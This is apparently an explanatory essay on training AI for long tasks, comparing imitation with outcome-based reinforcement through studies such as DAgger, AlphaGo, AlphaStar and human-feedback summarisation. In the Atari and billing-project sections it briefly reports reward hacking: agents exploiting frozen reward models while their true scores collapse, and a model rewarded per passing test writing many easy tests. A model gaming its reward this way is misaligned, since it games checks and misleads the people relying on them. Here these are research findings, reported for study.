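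The $e$ in this guarantee is also harder to keep small, because it is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, including strange ones. On the billing project, DAgger would take a lot of the expert's time. In every round, she would have to understand a half-finished system that a model had built and choose the best next action thousands of times. Her choices would still reflect her own way of working, just as the expert block stacker would keep telling the clumsy imitator to stack quickly.

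Reinforcement learning shares DAgger's main advantage of training the model in situations that its own actions produce. With an outcome-based reward, nobody has to label the steps. Compounding error is therefore a reason to use reinforcement on long tasks even if the developer only wants human-level work.

### The reliability sum

Many arguments about long tasks use a simpler calculation, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a task succeeds only when every step does, and each step succeeds with probability $p$, then a task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $p^T$. At 99% per step, the chance of success is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

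| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |

The last column is $\ln 0.5/\ln p$. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the achievable task ten times as long, so an improvement that looks negligible on short tests can matter a lot on long ones.

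This calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant, errors are independent, and nobody repairs them. It doesn't involve imitation, so it would apply equally to a person or a machine tool. It also differs from compounding error, where the error rate rises after the first mistake.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do harm. Then only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. Software engineers routinely work this way, and a failing test usually delays them by only a few minutes.

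Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute the idea that every step carries the same risk. They argue that perhaps 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context, and that serious errors cluster in those tokens. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens carry a 1% risk of error and the rest almost none, the whole text is right about 60% of the time. Their account combines other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together, but equal risk was only ever assumed for convenience.

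### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human fitted METR's results on real tasks roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant chance of failure, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

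He stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted success rates with the curve $e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $t$ is the task's length and $s$ sets the scale. A $k$ of 1 means that the failure rate is constant, and a $k$ below 1 means that it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. If an agent and a person each complete half of their one-hour tasks, these values imply that the agent will complete 35% of two-hour tasks and the person 41%. With a constant failure rate, both would complete 25%.

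But a falling curve does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose it survives each hour with 90% probability on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, although its failure rate never changes within any task. Zhao (2026) proved this in general in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then used repeated runs of the same task to help separate differences between tasks from changes within one. For five leading models in one METR data release, the repeated runs were evidence against a falling failure rate, under assumptions that the data could not verify. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human working times.

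So success rates alone are not enough to determine how well agents recover from mistakes, and transcripts give more direct evidence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read samples of agents' runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback.

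### When length carries no penalty

For more than a decade, researchers generally took the quadratic bound to mean that plain imitation is poorly suited to long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the penalty for length disappears under certain conditions.

Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations a learner needs, which changes the answer. For example, a policy might imitate an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, but depart from her choice on one step in a thousand. If its errors are spread evenly over tasks of 1,000 steps, about 63% of attempts contain at least one, so a handful of demonstrations will be enough to rule the policy out during training. If its errors are all concentrated in one attempt in a thousand, a small set of demonstrations may miss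 them, but the other 999 attempts go well. The quadratic bound combines errors that affect many attempts with errors that a small set of demonstrations would miss, and these cannot happen together.

What matters is how often the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, and the number of complete demonstrations controls this directly. If the learner chooses from $N$ possible policies after $n$ demonstrations, and no attempt can earn a total reward above $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it falls short of the expert by at most

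$$8R\,\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task does not appear. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound.

Language-model training meets several of the conditions. The learner must train with the logarithmic penalty, which pretraining and behavioural cloning both use. The range of policies must not grow with the length of the task, and a language model applies the same weights at every step. The total reward must not grow with length either, and it doesn't if the billing software is only graded pass or fail at the end.

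However, people do not always act the same way in the same situation. When the expert's actions vary, the general bound on how far the imitator falls short of the expert shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Longer tasks still don't loosen this bound if the total reward is fixed, but if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

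The most doubtful condition is that some setting of the weights must reproduce the expert exactly. An engineer draws on conversations and memories that no recording contains, and a finite network can only approximate her anyway. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this case. They measured how far the learner's complete attempts differ from the expert's by

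$$\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce the attempt $x$. Even if some available policy comes very close to the expert, next-token prediction may select one whose distance is larger by a factor that grows with length. Ignoring constants, a best possible distance of 0.0001 can become 0.1 over 1,000 steps. Other ways of scoring each step separately have the same problem. A method that avoids it exists in theory but is computationally impractical.

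Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reach a more favourable result by measuring distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the training penalty reflects. The factor no longer grows with length. The error from having too few demonstrations grows in proportion to length, but more data can reduce it. This is only partly reassuring, because the divergence over a whole attempt is the sum of the divergences at each step, so a network that falls slightly short of the expert at every step still falls further short on a longer task.

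Foster and colleagues found the same division in their experiments. They trained networks to copy a simulated walking figure and an Atari game player on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. The copies had the same architecture as the experts, so an exact match was possible, and longer tasks did not make them noticeably worse. A small language model that had to close brackets in the right order did get worse as the strings got longer. The researchers attributed this to the more complex policy that longer strings require. Real projects are more like the bracket task, because a month of engineering involves ideas that never come up in an afternoon.

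### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model's earlier outputs are part of the text it continues, so its mistakes can influence what it does next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it sees one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

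In a test of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though extra knowledge was no help in the task.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each update against the model's own previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself make later updates count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Length barely affected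 models with more than 200 billion parameters, but wrong answers in the record still made them less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues call this form of compounding error self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models are trained to predict human writing, in which a wrong sum is more likely to follow a page of wrong sums than a page of correct ones.

By contrast, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement to reason before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 in their reasoning mode whatever the record contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect of earlier errors. These results fit the idea that reinforcement trains a model to get the task right rather than to continue the text. But the experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without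 looking back at their old answers. Hiding old turns from an ordinary model also helped, so reinforcement may not be the only reason for the difference.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Even very large models could handle no more than about six words without written reasoning. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Taking a majority vote among many short answers helped much less than reasoning at length.

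Adding numbers is very different from engineering, where many next actions are acceptable and a worker can go back and fix mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed agents on three benchmarks that were more realistic. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgements are subjective. Some errors on long tasks may have a more mechanical cause. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) predicted accuracy on repetitive tasks well by assuming that small inaccuracies in a network's attention mechanism build up until they cross a threshold.

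### The missing records of long work

Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the number of complete demonstrations, so a learner copying month-long projects needs month-long records. People publish large amounts of finished work, but rarely the months of attempts, dead ends and decisions behind it. The billing company's archive would hold the final program and perhaps a list of changes. It would not show the three days the engineer spent on an approach that failed, or how she realised that it had failed. A policy trained by imitation most needs demonstrations like these, which show how to recover from mistakes.

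Even detailed public records have this gap. Programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, propose changes in "pull requests" that colleagues review. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) points out that a pull request shows which files changed but obscures how the developer found them, what she read before editing, and how test results altered her plan. It adds that good records from expert annotators are expensive to collect.

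A leading developer could afford demonstrations of a thousand month-long projects, which would take 160,000 hours and cost $16 million at an assumed $100 an hour. It is much less certain that a model would learn enough from them about all other such projects.

Several 2026 projects tried to get more out of existing records. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) follows the references between pull requests to link them into chains, so that a model can learn how a feature develops over many changes. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes training on sequences of up to several dozen changes, along with logs from building and testing programs. The developers still had to add recordings of AI agents, because the human material lacked examples of using tools over many steps and recovering from failures.

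Another approach keeps the human's finished answer and has a model produce the missing steps. In *Learning to Commit* (2026), an agent first attempts a change that a human developer once made, then sees the accepted version and writes down what it should have done differently. Like DAgger, this starts from the learner's own attempt, but the developer's answer shows only the end result, not what to do next from the agent's half-finished version. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the known fix to judge which intermediate steps of an agent's attempt are worth imitating, since a poor process can still produce a correct program.

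More demonstrations do not always help. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that a smaller, well-chosen set of long recordings produced more reliable agents than the full set. Agents trained on short stretches gave up too early, while those trained on the longest persisted too long. Many collections of demonstrations also keep only successful attempts, so they are already selected by outcome.

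Finished work can also serve as a target in place of a demonstration. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that turns existing software projects into exercises. In each exercise, an agent builds a complete project from a written specification, and automatic checks test the result. Training on these exercises raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score by 22.6 percentage points on a benchmark of building whole projects, and by 8.5 points on average across five benchmarks. The training did not need a record of the original developers' months of work, because the model had to find its own way to a program that passed the checks.

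## How can rewarding outcomes take a model past its demonstrators?

If one of the model's attempts at the billing project is better than anything the engineers recorded, an outcome-based reward can make similar attempts more common, even if nobody understands why the attempt worked.

### From a score to a change in the weights

A count of wrong invoices doesn't indicate which of a model's billions of weights should change, or in which direction. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of algorithms that get round this. The model makes an attempt by drawing each action at random from its policy. If the attempt scores well, training makes every action in it slightly more likely in the situation where the model took it. If it scores badly, training makes those actions less likely. Researchers call the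 resulting direction of change the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $R$ is the total reward of one attempt, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ given $h_t$, everything that has happened so far. $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The baseline $b$ is the score that counts as neither good nor bad.

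If the model produces a whole attempt $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y)$, its expected reward is $\sum_y p_\theta(y)R(y)$. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, and $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, so the gradient is the average of $R\,\nabla\log p$ over the model's own attempts. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms for the outside world that do not depend on the weights.

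Behavioural cloning uses the same sum of log-probabilities as the policy gradient, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) sets the two formulas side by side. In cloning, the actions come from a demonstrator and all count equally, while in the policy gradient they come from the model and count in proportion to the reward. The policy gradient can be computed without knowing how the reward depends on the actions, so the reward can come from a program, an electricity meter or a customer.

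Developers often use the average reward of several attempts at the same task as the baseline $b$. If 4 of 16 attempts at the billing project succeed, $b$ is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A baseline that does not depend on the attempt being weighted makes training updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The effects of habits that appear equally often in successes and failures, such as a way of naming variables, largely cancel out.

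### Copying one's own successes

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there is no baseline. Failed attempts then drop out of the formula, which becomes

$$P(\text{success})\times\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\mid \text{success}\right].$$

Apart from the factor in front, this is the gradient for imitating the model's own successful attempts. Researchers can therefore get a similar effect by having the model make many attempts, discarding the failures, training it to imitate the rest, and repeating. This procedure, often called expert iteration, is partly imitation and partly reinforcement, because the model imitates attempts chosen by their outcomes.

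An example shows how it moves a model away from human practice. Engineers in the recorded projects use method A 95% of the time, and it succeeds 20% of the time. They use method B in the other 5%, and it succeeds 60% of the time. A perfect imitator keeps these proportions and succeeds in

$$0.95\times0.2+0.05\times0.6=22\%$$

of its projects. Lowering the temperature makes it slightly worse, because it then always picks the popular method and succeeds 20% of the time.

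If the imitator now makes 100 attempts, on average 19 succeed with method A and 3 with method B. A model that copies only these successes uses B in 3 projects out of 22. Each further round again triples the odds that the model uses B, since B succeeds three times as often as A.

| Rounds of copying successes | Odds of B to A | Projects that use B | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:19 | 5% | 22% |
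| 1 | 3:19 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 9:19 | 32% | 33% |
| 3 | 27:19 | 59% | 43% |
| 4 | 81:19 | 81% | 52% |

No engineer had to know that B was better. But if the model never tries B, tripling how often it does so has no effect, and the success rate stays at 20% however many rounds the company runs.

In this example the model ends up better than the average engineer, but no better than the few who always used B. A model can surpass every engineer by combining good choices that no single engineer combined. Suppose a project involves four design decisions, and engineers independently choose the better option 5% of the time at each. Only one project in 160,000 would get all four right, so the records almost certainly contain none. If each good choice raises the chance of success by itself, training can make the four choices common one after another, until the model produces a design that no engineer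 has. If the choices help only when all four are present, the model must first find the combination by chance, which takes 160,000 attempts on average.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of filtered imitation to reasoning in *STaR*. A language model with 6 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning for each question before answering. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers and trained the model on it. For questions it got wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. After several rounds, it answered 72.5% of questions correctly on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60% for the same model trained to give answers directly. This was still well below human performance, but it showed that a model could improve its reasoning with almost no human examples of reasoning, given a way to check the answers.

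Filtered imitation and the policy gradient can still favour different approaches when rewards are more than pass or fail. In the earlier example of two rewrites, the careful approach always scores 80, while the reckless one scores 100 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Copying only the attempts that scored 100 therefore favours the reckless approach. If the model uses each approach half the time, a policy gradient with the average score as its baseline has $b=45$. Every careful attempt gets a weight of 35. Reckless attempts get 55 one time in ten and −45 the other nine times, which averages −35, so training moves the model towards the careful approach.

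In practice, the policy gradient also seems to work better for language models than imitating successful attempts when the reward is pass or fail, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay attributes this to imitation wasting effort on incidental details of those attempts, but gives no measurements. The formula suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation, because copying fresh successes moves the model in the same direction on average. Using failures for comparison, and how often the developer collects new attempts, could account for some of the difference.

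### Games, where the score settled the matter

By 2022, forecasters could point to several systems that had first imitated people and then improved through reinforcement. The cleanest comparison came from the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. They then used a policy gradient to train a copy of this network on games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end of the game.

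The reinforced network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only by imitation. Neither network looked ahead in this test, so the full AlphaGo program's search cannot explain the difference. Training with a single number as the reward at the end of each game was enough to improve play across a couple of hundred moves.

AlphaGo Zero, described the following year in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), learned without human games. It started from random play and trained its network on the results of games against itself and on moves chosen by search. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. Because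 AlphaGo Zero also learned from search, this result is weaker evidence for the policy gradient than the earlier comparison, but it shows how far good prediction of human moves can fall short of good play.

StarCraft II, a computer game of war and economic management, was closer to ordinary computer work because a player sees only part of the map and takes thousands of actions in a match. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). This version ranked above 84% of human players. After reinforcement learning in matches against a changing population of other versions, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

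This was a large gain, but AlphaStar was still among the best players rather than better than all of them, and reinforcement never fully replaced imitation. Throughout training, the researchers penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the imitator's choices and gave it extra rewards for following strategies that people had used. Some of the improvement also came from choosing which games to imitate. Before reinforcement, the researchers trained the imitator further on about 16,000 games won by very strong players, which raised its win rate against a built-in opponent from 87% to 96% in one type of match.

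None of these systems needed people to judge the play, because the score came from the game itself. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the score from the learner in nine video games. An agent first imitated human players. It then learned from comparisons between pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, through a reward model like the one Christiano and colleagues had used for the backflip.

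With about 1,000 comparisons, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It played better than people at Pong and at Enduro, a racing game. The Enduro result is less impressive because the person who supplied the demonstrations played rather poorly. In Private Eye, a detective game, the feedback made performance much worse unless the researchers also trained the reward model to prefer the human demonstrations to the agent's play.

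Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about human judgement of long work. In most runs a program made the comparisons, using the true score, which the agent could not see. When people did the judging, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The person or program also saw less than two seconds of play at a time, so the feedback did not depend on how a whole game turned out, even though Ibarz and colleagues could measure final performance objectively.

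They also took the reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In three games, the agents found ways to collect ever more predicted reward while their actual scores collapsed. This persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models. When feedback continued during training, the judge could mark down a new trick soon after the agent began using it.

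In June 2022, just before Cotra published her forecast, OpenAI tried the same order of training in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools from them. The researchers collected about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022, *Video PreTraining*). The videos did not show which keys the players had pressed, so the researchers trained a second network on about 2,000 hours of recordings that included the key presses, and used it to infer the missing actions. The main model then learned to imitate the players.

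With imitation alone, the model could make wooden and stone tools. The researchers then trained it to imitate players starting new games, and after that used reinforcement to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which can take a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The resulting model made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. A model trained by reinforcement from random weights earned almost no reward. When the researchers skipped the extra imitation, the model learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace but never to smelt the ore, probably because it so rarely tried, as in the two-method example when the share of B is close to zero.

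These results are good evidence that rewards can improve on imitation when scores are clear and attempts are easy to repeat. But they covered minutes of activity, and the company in Cotra's scenario would have to make the same method work on projects that last for weeks.

### Summaries, where people were the judges

Writing has no built-in score, so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) relied on human judgments. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 of these choices, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model would score highly. The reward came only after the whole summary, so this was an outcome-based reward for a very short task.

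In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, was preferred to them 43% of the time. These were ordinary users, and their summaries are far from the best that people can write.

A rating of this kind measures what readers like on a fairly quick reading. The reinforced models wrote longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer, and correcting for length reduced the advantage of a larger reinforced model from about 70% to about 65%. Training too hard against the reward model eventually produced summaries that scored higher but that people liked less. The experiment supports the premise that people can judge some things better than they can demonstrate them, but a high rating is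 much weaker evidence of a good summary than a win at Go is of good play.

### One reward for thousands of actions

The policy gradient applies the same weight, $R-b$, to every action in an attempt. When the billing software fails, training discourages the decision that ruined it along with the hundreds of sensible edits around it. When the software works, training also rewards any mistakes that happened not to matter. These errors average out because good actions occur more often in successful attempts, but that can take a very large number of attempts. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes the same problem with rewards for programming, which show that a program failed but not where or why.

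Suppose choosing one database over another early in a project raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. To distinguish that difference from chance at two standard errors, the company would need about 200 attempts with each database. If the difference were only one percentage point, it would need about 20,000 with each. Long projects contain more decisions, so each one often makes a smaller difference to the final result. Each attempt gives evidence about all its decisions at once, so the company doesn't need a separate experiment for each decision, but the other decisions add noise to the evidence about any one of them.

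One remedy is to train a second network, called a value function, to predict the final reward from the current state of the work. If it predicted a 40% chance of success before the database decision and 70% after, the decision would receive a credit of 0.3 instead of sharing the final score with everything else. Older reinforcement learning systems relied heavily on such predictions. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that researchers have tried them with language models and found that they do worse than comparing several attempts at the same task. Learning to predict accurately how a half-finished software project will turn out may be about as hard as learning to do the project.

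Long attempts also take longer to produce, because a model must write every step before it can receive the reward. Faster computers cannot speed up some outcomes either. The company can test a billing program on last year's orders in minutes, but it must wait a year to learn whether customers are still content, and by then the model that made the attempt will be a year out of date.

### When no attempt succeeds

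If all 16 attempts at a task fail, the rewards and the baseline are all zero. Every weight in the formula is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempts. This happens in about 3% of groups of 16 when the success rate is 20%, and in more than 98% when it is one in a thousand.

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a model had to assign words to categories and received a reward only for an exact match. It matched too rarely to learn from this reward, and its average reward stayed near zero through 100,000 episodes. When the reward instead measured how close an answer was in meaning to a larger model's answer, the model did learn, and its average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards use different scales, so their final values are weak evidence of which model was better at the task.

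Partial credit can therefore get training started, as the rewards for intermediate items did in Minecraft, but it can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Human judges in the Atari experiments tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the approved movement and got no further. In the billing project, a reward for every passing test might train a model to write many easy tests.

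### Cotra's effective horizon

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). Her largest source of uncertainty was the length of the feedback loop. She defined the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made the model better or worse. She measured this in subjective seconds, the time the same experience would take at human speed.

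When a model predicts text, every token gives some evidence, so the effective horizon can be about a second. If the only evidence about a change is whether a company succeeds, it could be years. Her estimate of the computing needed for training has three factors:

$$\text{training computation}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computation per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of horizons' worth of experience a model with $P$ parameters needs. Multiplying $H$ by a thousand multiplies the computation required by a thousand. Her median estimate for a transformative model ranged from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations, depending on the horizon.

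She estimated the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed about 3 billion parameters and an effective horizon of one hour, since a person needs hours of play to get good at a new game. With her values of $K$ and $\alpha$, the model would need about 65 billion hours of play, costing around $200 million. With a horizon of one second, the formula gives a cost of less than $60,000.

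The effective horizon can be far shorter than the task, however. Cotra imagined a robot that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the lesson is very simple. Learning to coordinate its limbs is much harder, but gives feedback almost at once. If $N$ is the share of learning that has a one-step horizon and $M$ the share that has the long one, the effective horizon might be

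$$\frac{N\times1+M\times10{,}000}{N+M}.$$

If $N$ is a thousand times as large as $M$, this comes to about 11 steps. Cotra saw something similar in OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2. Matches last around 20 minutes, but the system learned to beat strong players with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre long-term strategy. She did not know whether her toy calculation represented real training.

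Cotra also expected developers to look for short-horizon substitutes. A model can imitate an expert whose actions already reflect long experience, or receive a person's immediate judgement about what will work out later, much as a child is praised for doing homework. It could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Her 2020 work therefore qualifies the later forecast, because long tasks do not automatically require long episodes, and developers save more by avoiding longer ones.

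The idea has proved hard to use for prediction. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that researchers cannot reliably measure a task's horizon, and that applying the formula directly overestimates how much training long tasks require. Developers can do most of the training on short or gradually harder tasks and use only a little data from the longest. But the underlying concern remains. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* illustrates it with the example that a developer cannot have a model found a billion companies the way it can have one predict a billion tokens.

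### How much can one episode teach?

Information theory gives another way to describe the cost. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded gives at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.76 at 22%, and about 0.01 at one in a thousand.

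In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compared how much information reinforcement learning and pretraining provide per token. He estimated that a token of text gives a well-trained model about 3 bits of new information. A reasoning model of the time might write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a signal of whether its answer was right, so it would get less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people over an hour, he guessed that an attempt might take a million tokens. Reinforcement learning would then provide less than a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

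Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies similar arithmetic to complete training runs. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero by reinforcement for 5.3 million episodes, without first training it to imitate examples of reasoning. At one bit per episode, the rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that much in under 2 million tokens, or about a dozen novels.

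It is surprising, then, that such training changes models so much. Ord warned that these figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information is more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board may contain many bits but help with almost nothing. His best guess was that reinforcement works by teaching narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If he is right, a model reinforced on billing software could become excellent at it without getting much better at unrelated work.

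*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the arithmetic in this argument but disputes the conclusion. Pretraining provides a lot of information about which word comes next, but most of it has no bearing on whether a project will succeed. The little information a reward provides is all about success. A few relevant bits can be enough if the model already has most of the abilities it needs and only has to use them differently.

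Morris and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They took a language model with about 7 billion parameters and let training adjust only 13 numbers, which fill 26 bytes. Reinforcement on school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitation of written solutions, with the same 13 numbers, raised it to 83%. Imitation needed a far larger adjustment to do well, which fits the view that a model trained this way has to absorb many details of the solutions that don't matter for getting the answer right.

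Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all the skill must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this family of models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make the adjustment unusually easy. Their result explains how a small amount of information can bring out an existing ability. It is weaker evidence that one bit per attempt could teach a model something that people don't know and that the model hasn't already partly learned.

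The arithmetic also doesn't show how quickly performance rises as developers spend more on computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that using 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement typically improves performance as much as using 100 times as much at run time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind such estimates are limited.

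### Why imitation still comes first

If a 1,000-step task requires every step to succeed and steps fail independently, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate for the whole task from about one in 23,000 attempts to about one in three. Better imitation can therefore provide enough successful attempts for reinforcement to learn from, on a task where it would otherwise learn almost nothing. Reinforcement can then reduce the remaining errors.

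Ibarz and colleagues found that agents given feedback on their play but no demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the games where demonstrations helped, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode of play, was enough to improve performance significantly. People had shown the agent where the rewards were, so it no longer had to find them by chance.

AlphaGo Zero managed without this help because Go supplies achievable tasks. When a player faces a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so even random moves produce as many successes as failures. The opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the difficulty matched to the player's skill. The billing project has no opponent to adjust its difficulty in this way.

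For the same reason, developers of language models have added a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns to predict data that resembles the later tasks, such as records of agents using tools. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the aim is for the model to succeed some of the time and for reinforcement learning to have as little as possible left to change.

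Starting from human behaviour also affects which discoveries a model is likely to make. The model will often try variations on what people do, so reinforcement can find improvements a few steps away from human practice and then build on them. A method that shares no steps with human practice may start with a probability so small that the model never tries it. Expert demonstrations can make this worse if they are too uniform. If the company had removed the 5% of projects that used method B because B looked unprofessional, its imitator would have had no examples of B to learn from before reinforcement began.

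## Could search at run time have replaced outcome rewards?

A developer with a model that imitates well could get better work from it without further training. The model would attempt a task many times, a program or a person would compare the attempts, and the developer would deliver the best one. If this run-time search works well enough, developers won't need to reinforce the model on outcomes, even if all four premises about imitation and long work are true.

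### One success in many attempts

The simplest version is best-of-$n$ sampling. The model makes $n$ separate attempts at the same task, a verifier scores them, and the attempt with the highest score becomes the answer. If each of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=5\%$ and $k=50$, this is about 92%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 will therefore usually succeed at least once in 50 attempts, but the success is only useful if someone can recognise it.

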